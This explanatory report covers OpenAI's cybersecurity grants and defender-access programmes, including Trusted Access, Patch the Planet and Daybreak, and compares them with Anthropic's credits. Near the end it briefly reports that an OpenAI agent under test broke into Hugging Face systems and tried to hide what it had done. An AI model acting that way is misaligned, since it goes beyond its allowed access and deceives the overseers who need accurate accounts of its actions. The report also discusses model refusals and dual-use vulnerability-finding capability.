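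The test has 228 code scenarios. Ullah and colleagues wrote 48 and took 30 from real open-source projects, pairing flawed code with a repaired version in each case. Without the repaired versions, a model that calls everything dangerous would get a perfect score. The other 150 scenarios contain code altered in ways that should not affect a competent reader's verdict, such as new function names, extra spaces or harmless additions.

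GPT-4 did best on the 48 hand-written scenarios, but its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers only asked whether the code contained a given flaw, it was right 27 times, little better than guessing. With worked examples and step-by-step instructions, it was right 43 times. Small changes to the code could still cause errors. In tests with altered code, GPT-4 was wrong in 17% of cases and PaLM 2 in 26%. Adding a safe use of a function widely considered risky could lead GPT-4 to report a flaw in sound code.

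The flaws from real projects were harder for the models. Ullah and colleagues chose 15 that had become public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Every model got several wrong, and they often reported flaws in code that developers had already repaired. These false alarms would waste a lot of a developer's time. Ullah and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for finding security flaws.

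That verdict was right for 2023 but no longer holds for later models. The 2023 models could not reliably recognise flaws that people had already found and described. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had found vulnerabilities in open-source software, which it would disclose to the affected projects, and had leading scores on public code-security benchmarks. Pairing flawed code with repaired code, as the test did, is still a good way to catch a model that raises too many false alarms.

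### How much the grants contributed

It is hard to tell how much of this work happened because of OpenAI's grants. Of the three papers from Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Boston, only the Santa Cruz paper mentions the program. In it, Castro and colleagues thank OpenAI's "Cybergrant program" for API credits and funding, which suggests the award included money as well as credits. They also had support from the US Air Force's research office and a transport-security centre funded by the US Department of Transportation.

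Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI without naming the program, along with the National Science Foundation, Google, IBM, Open Philanthropy and the Department of Homeland Security. The thanks could also refer to Berkeley's superalignment grant from OpenAI's nonprofit. API credits alone would have paid for little of the study, because the researchers ran the experiments on open models they retrained themselves. Their main use of an OpenAI model was to have GPT-4 judge the quality of the answers.

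Only the matching people and topic link the Boston study to the grant. Ullah and colleagues credit the Red Hat Collaboratory and the National Science Foundation, but not OpenAI. They tested the models four months after the program opened, so the study may have helped the group win its grant rather than resulting from it. OpenAI should know which came first because applicants disclosed their earlier research, but it has not published this information.

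Even a clear acknowledgment would not show what a lab would have done without the money. A group with as many funders as Wagner's might well have written the same paper anyway. Credits could make more difference to labs held back by the cost of using models. Ullah and colleagues limited one experiment to a single prompt because of their budget, and a $10,000 credit would have removed that kind of limit. Heinle told BetaKit that CoGuard was already considering language models for its rules when it saw the grant as a chance to test the idea, so the grant may only have made the project happen sooner.

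To judge the program's effect, outsiders would need at least the size and start date of each award, and preferably the original proposals. OpenAI has published only the size of the fund and of its basic unit. The papers therefore tell us more about the kind of researcher OpenAI chose to support than about what its money achieved.

### Free ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI also supported defenders who had no research project. By June 2024 it had given free ChatGPT Plus accounts to "many in the cybersecurity community", though it did not say how many or how it chose them. It said defenders commonly used ChatGPT to put technical jargon and log entries into simpler language, write code for examining evidence during an investigation, and summarise incidents when time was short.

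That month OpenAI said it would extend the offer to ChatGPT Team and Enterprise, the versions for organisations. OpenAI began with the Research and Education Network for Uganda, which connects the country's universities and research institutions. The company did not say how many accounts the network would receive or for how long.

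## From research grants to credits for security companies, 2025 to 2026

On 26 March 2025 OpenAI invited a wider range of proposals and named five priorities. Two of them, patching software and detecting intruders, were close to ideas it had suggested in 2023, although it now singled out advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for months. A third was to make AI more accurate and reliable when it works with existing security tools. The other two were meant to protect AI systems themselves, by keeping models from leaking private training data and making AI agents harder to attack. OpenAI had already funded work in both areas, on leaks at Dartmouth and on prompt injection at Berkeley.

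OpenAI also added microgrants, small awards of API credits for trying out an idea quickly. A microgrant suits someone without a budget, such as a student who wants to find out within a few weeks whether a model can sort security alarms. OpenAI did not say how large the awards would be.

OpenAI next expanded the program on 5 February 2026, when it committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. It wanted teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which favoured established teams over newcomers such as students. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and most commercial products contain some. OpenAI wrote on the program's page the same day that the program would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models". In 2023 it had also wanted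 to measure what models could do in security and to improve the discussion around them.

### Why the credits came with identity checks

OpenAI announced the $10 million alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model for security work so far. GPT-4 had been bad at exploiting flaws in 2023. OpenAI wrote that by 2026 its models could work on a complex task for hours or days without help.

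That made it more important to tell defenders from attackers. A developer and an intruder with a copy of the code could both use the same words to ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", OpenAI's example. Refusing the request leaves the developer without help, but complying may help the intruder, and a stronger model helps more.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and ran automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. It admitted that these measures could get in the way of legitimate security work. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched that day, users whose identity OpenAI has checked face fewer restrictions, and researchers who need still more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

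For advanced security work, approval can matter more than money. OpenAI later built a test of how often its models carry out advanced security tasks instead of refusing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, completed 95%. A researcher with a large credit but no approval would have had most requests like these refused.

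An identity check does not stop an approved user from turning dishonest or a thief from taking over an approved account. OpenAI responded to the risk of account theft by requiring hardware security keys (small physical devices for logging in) from September. It also added monitoring for unauthorised use.

The head start for defenders is also temporary. OpenAI was in a hurry because it expected other companies to release many models with strong security skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. If attackers will soon have similar tools, credits are most useful to defenders who can use them now, and a team that already fixes widely used software can start sooner than a lab with a three-year research plan.

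### The first four recipients

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists four companies as the initial recipients: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Socket and Semgrep sell tools that check code for security problems, including the outside code that developers build into their own programs. Calif and Trail of Bits employ researchers who look for flaws. The eight grantees OpenAI named in 2024 were five university groups, two companies and one individual.

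Socket uses OpenAI's models to look for malicious packages. A package is ready-made code that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Attackers sometimes publish a harmful one, and other projects may download it automatically within minutes. According to *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026), Socket examines each new package's code, behaviour and publishing history almost as soon as it appears. Gooding credits this system with spotting the malicious package behind an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, within six minutes of the package's publication.

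The six-minute figure comes from Socket, which reported the detection in the same post that announced its selection. The system was therefore already working, so the figure is little evidence of the grant's effect. Gooding says that Socket had invested in the approach before OpenAI's programs existed.

Semgrep combines language models with fixed rules to find flaws, decide which ones matter and suggest repairs. Semgrep (2026) claims that the combination finds up to eight times as many real flaws as a language model alone, with 50% fewer false alarms. If a model alone reported 10 real flaws and 90 false alarms, the combination would at best report 80 real flaws and 45 false alarms, raising the share of reports that are real flaws from 10% to 64%. But Semgrep did not describe the test behind these figures. It also compared the combination with a language model alone and not with its rules alone,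 so the figures don't show how much the language model adds.

Semgrep also reports that users agree with 95% of its decisions about which findings matter, across more than six million findings. A busy developer may accept a decision without checking it, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the decisions are.

Gooding called the grant program "a new initiative", although it was almost three years old. The mistake is understandable, because by then the program had ten times the money, a different kind of recipient and a new purpose, and it came with access to restricted models. Neither Socket nor Semgrep mentioned a paper, dataset or free tool that its grant would produce. OpenAI still asks applicants to aim for public benefit. Companies like these can provide it by keeping harmful packages away from everyone, but that is harder for an outsider to check than a published paper.

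OpenAI did not say how much any of the four received, and it has not published how much of the $10 million it has awarded. The four probably received less than an even split of $2.5 million each, because OpenAI invited more teams to apply. It was still taking applications on 2 July 2026. The form then offered a full research grant as well as credits alone, so OpenAI may not have given up cash awards entirely.

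OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, gives some idea of what credits can buy. In one run, an automated system confirmed 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine, and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million in API usage, or about $1,270 per flaw. At that rate, $10 million would cover about 7,900 flaws, and the $10,000 unit of 2023 would cover about eight. The estimate excludes the wages of the engineers who built the system and the time Linux's maintainers need to review the patches.

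### Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits and Calif took on a larger role on 22 June 2026, when OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, an effort to repair open-source software. Trail of Bits was the main partner, and Calif and HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, also took part. OpenAI supplied the models and was "funding expert security researchers" for the work, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether any of the program's $10 million went into the project.

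Patch the Planet responds to a problem created by better models, which let anyone produce bug reports, many of them wrong. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Teams that small can't read thousands of reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an engineer first asks the maintainers what help they want. Engineers then reproduce each suspected flaw, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write a patch. The maintainers decide whether to accept it.

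Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, the company's engineers worked on 19 projects, including the programming languages Python and Go. They filed 51 public issues and submitted 64 sets of changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37 patches.

The models saved the most time in setting up tests. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model for approved defenders, built a complete fuzzing setup for one heavily reviewed library in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. The engineers also had the model search for flaws similar to old, published ones in other places. They also gave the same input to several programs that follow the same standard and investigated any differences in the outputs.

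By early November the project had grown to 72 codebases, and Trail of Bits was publishing a running tally.

| Stage | Number | Share of reported issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch accepted by maintainers | 472 | 23% |

In June, Trail of Bits had written that finding bugs was "now the easy part", and the tally supports this. Two thirds of the issues had no patch yet, even though the project was designed around patching. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the existing patches, and the rest were still open. The main shortage was therefore of finished patches, not willing maintainers, though some of the unpatched issues may have been found only recently.

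Trail of Bits also publishes praise from maintainers. One, whose project had a security audit the year before, said the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another said the engineers found long-lived flaws that several audits and a large AI search had missed. Trail of Bits chose these comments for a page that recruits new projects, so they do not represent everyone who took part. The comments are fairly specific, though, and several maintainers valued the accuracy of the reports more than the number of reports.

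### Daybreak and the $1 billion pledge

Patch the Planet belongs to Daybreak, a wider program that OpenAI launched in May 2026. Daybreak combines the company's security models, Trusted Access's identity checks, and Codex Security, which scans code and proposes repairs. In August OpenAI divided access into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers common work such as scanning one's own code and testing patches. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations the specialised models, which can also work out whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

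Daybreak Red resembles the offensive work that OpenAI still excluded from the grant program in July. JPMorgan Chase, for example, uses OpenAI's security models to attack its own systems. OpenAI treats this as defence because the owner has agreed to it. By that standard, the grant program's ban would mainly apply to attacks without permission, but OpenAI has not reworded it to make that clear.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. It gave priority to organisations with small security budgets, starting in the United States: water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The announcement does not mention the Cybersecurity Grant Program, and applicants use a separate form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.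 The pledge is therefore separate from the $10 million.

OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within six months, by early March 2027, or about $167 million a month. In September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, so each would have to use $500,000 on average if no others joined. A small water company is unlikely to use anywhere near that much. OpenAI did not break the sum down into model use, which costs it less than the list price, and staff time for training and support, so the pledge is hard to compare with a cash budget.

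Training may matter more than the models for the smallest organisations, because a town's water supplier, for example, may have nobody who can judge whether a reported flaw is real. OpenAI started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps US public agencies with cyber threats, to give an initial group access and guided practice. OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help after attacks on US water systems.

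OpenAI followed with a smaller offer on 1 December. It will pay for up to $25 million in credits on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Eligible customers in essential services can each get $50,000 towards Daybreak models, enough for 500 customers, and the credits expire on 31 March 2027. The credits may count towards the $1 billion, since they are for the same kinds of organisation and expire four weeks after the six-month target. At $50,000 each, it would take 20,000 organisations to use the full $1 billion.

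### Anthropic's credits for defenders

OpenAI's rival Anthropic made larger commitments than the grant program's $10 million, also mostly in credits. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund for open-source security. *Anthropic、Mythos 5の防御利用を拡大* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, reports that the fund pays in credits for Anthropic's Claude models.

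| Commitment in 2026 | Company | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program, February | OpenAI | $10 million | API credits |
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | up to $100 million | credits |
| Project Glasswing donations, April | Anthropic | $4 million | cash |
| Open-source security fund, August | Anthropic | $35 million | credits |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | OpenAI | $1 billion | subsidised access, training and support |
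| AWS offer, December | OpenAI | up to $25 million | AWS credits for Daybreak models |

Anthropic's $4 million is the smallest sum in the table, but it is cash, so it can also pay maintainers' wages. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. OpenAI's payments to researchers under Patch the Planet may partly serve the same purpose, but OpenAI has not published the amounts.

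In October Anthropic began free scans for open-source projects that sign up. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the reports go to maintainers without human review, while OpenAI's partners check every finding first. Anthropic's method can reach more projects quickly, but it leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms. That month Anthropic (2026) conceded that Project Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not reduced cyber risk enough. It also began sending engineers to organisations that run critical infrastructure, which *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) described as going beyond model access.

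### The arguments for and against credits

The best argument for credits is speed, because OpenAI can add them to an account at once. A repair to widely used software also protects people who have never heard of the program. For example, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026, and PHP's maintainers led the repair. Wiz, another security company, found the flaw independently at about the same time, so an attacker might soon have found it too.

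But the PHP repair and the rest of Patch the Planet needed skilled people as well as models. Engineers at Trail of Bits worked on the project full-time. The project's results are good evidence for giving strong models to experts and paying them to finish the work, but much weaker evidence for handing out credits alone.

The main objection is that credits make defenders dependent on one supplier. OpenAI does not let grantees exchange their credits for cash, so a grantee who builds a tool around its models will have to pay for them once the credits run out, or rebuild and retest the tool with another model. Identity checks also make switching harder, because a defender may have to go through another company's approval process before using its restricted models. Anthropic's credits raise the same concern. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic said participants would pay $25 per million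 tokens sent and $125 per million received after the credits ran out.

Dependence on a model is more serious for some work than for others. When Trail of Bits repairs Python, the patch remains useful whichever model helped write it, but Socket has to check new packages every day, so it will keep needing a model. The shift from research towards "large-scale deployment" therefore makes dependence a bigger problem than it was in 2023, when a lab could stop using the model once it finished its paper.

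Large companies can reduce the risk by using several suppliers. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks are on both OpenAI's list of Trusted Access participants and Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners. In June, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) noted that Anthropic's security models were unavailable, which showed the value of a second supplier. Small water companies and volunteer maintainers are less likely to have time to set up two systems. But their realistic alternative to OpenAI's credits may be no AI help at all, so I expect most would be better off accepting the credits.

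OpenAI wrote in April that participants in Trusted Access would help it "learn from real-world use" and improve its safety systems. Gooding described a "feedback loop" between model development and defensive work. Neither statement means that OpenAI trains its models on a grantee's code. Still, defenders who use these models may send OpenAI details of unfixed flaws, so they have to trust OpenAI's security.

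That trust came under strain in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) discussed the September pledge in light of this incident and noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to want good news about security, much as it may have wanted credibility with governments in 2023.

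The break-in cannot have prompted the $10 million commitment, which OpenAI made five months earlier. The $1 billion pledge came after the break-in, but also a week after OpenAI and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on AI-enabled attacks. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) reports that the companies urged AI developers to give defenders access to their models and help in using them, especially in critical infrastructure. The pledge did this, and OpenAI could have been responding to both the break-in and the letter.
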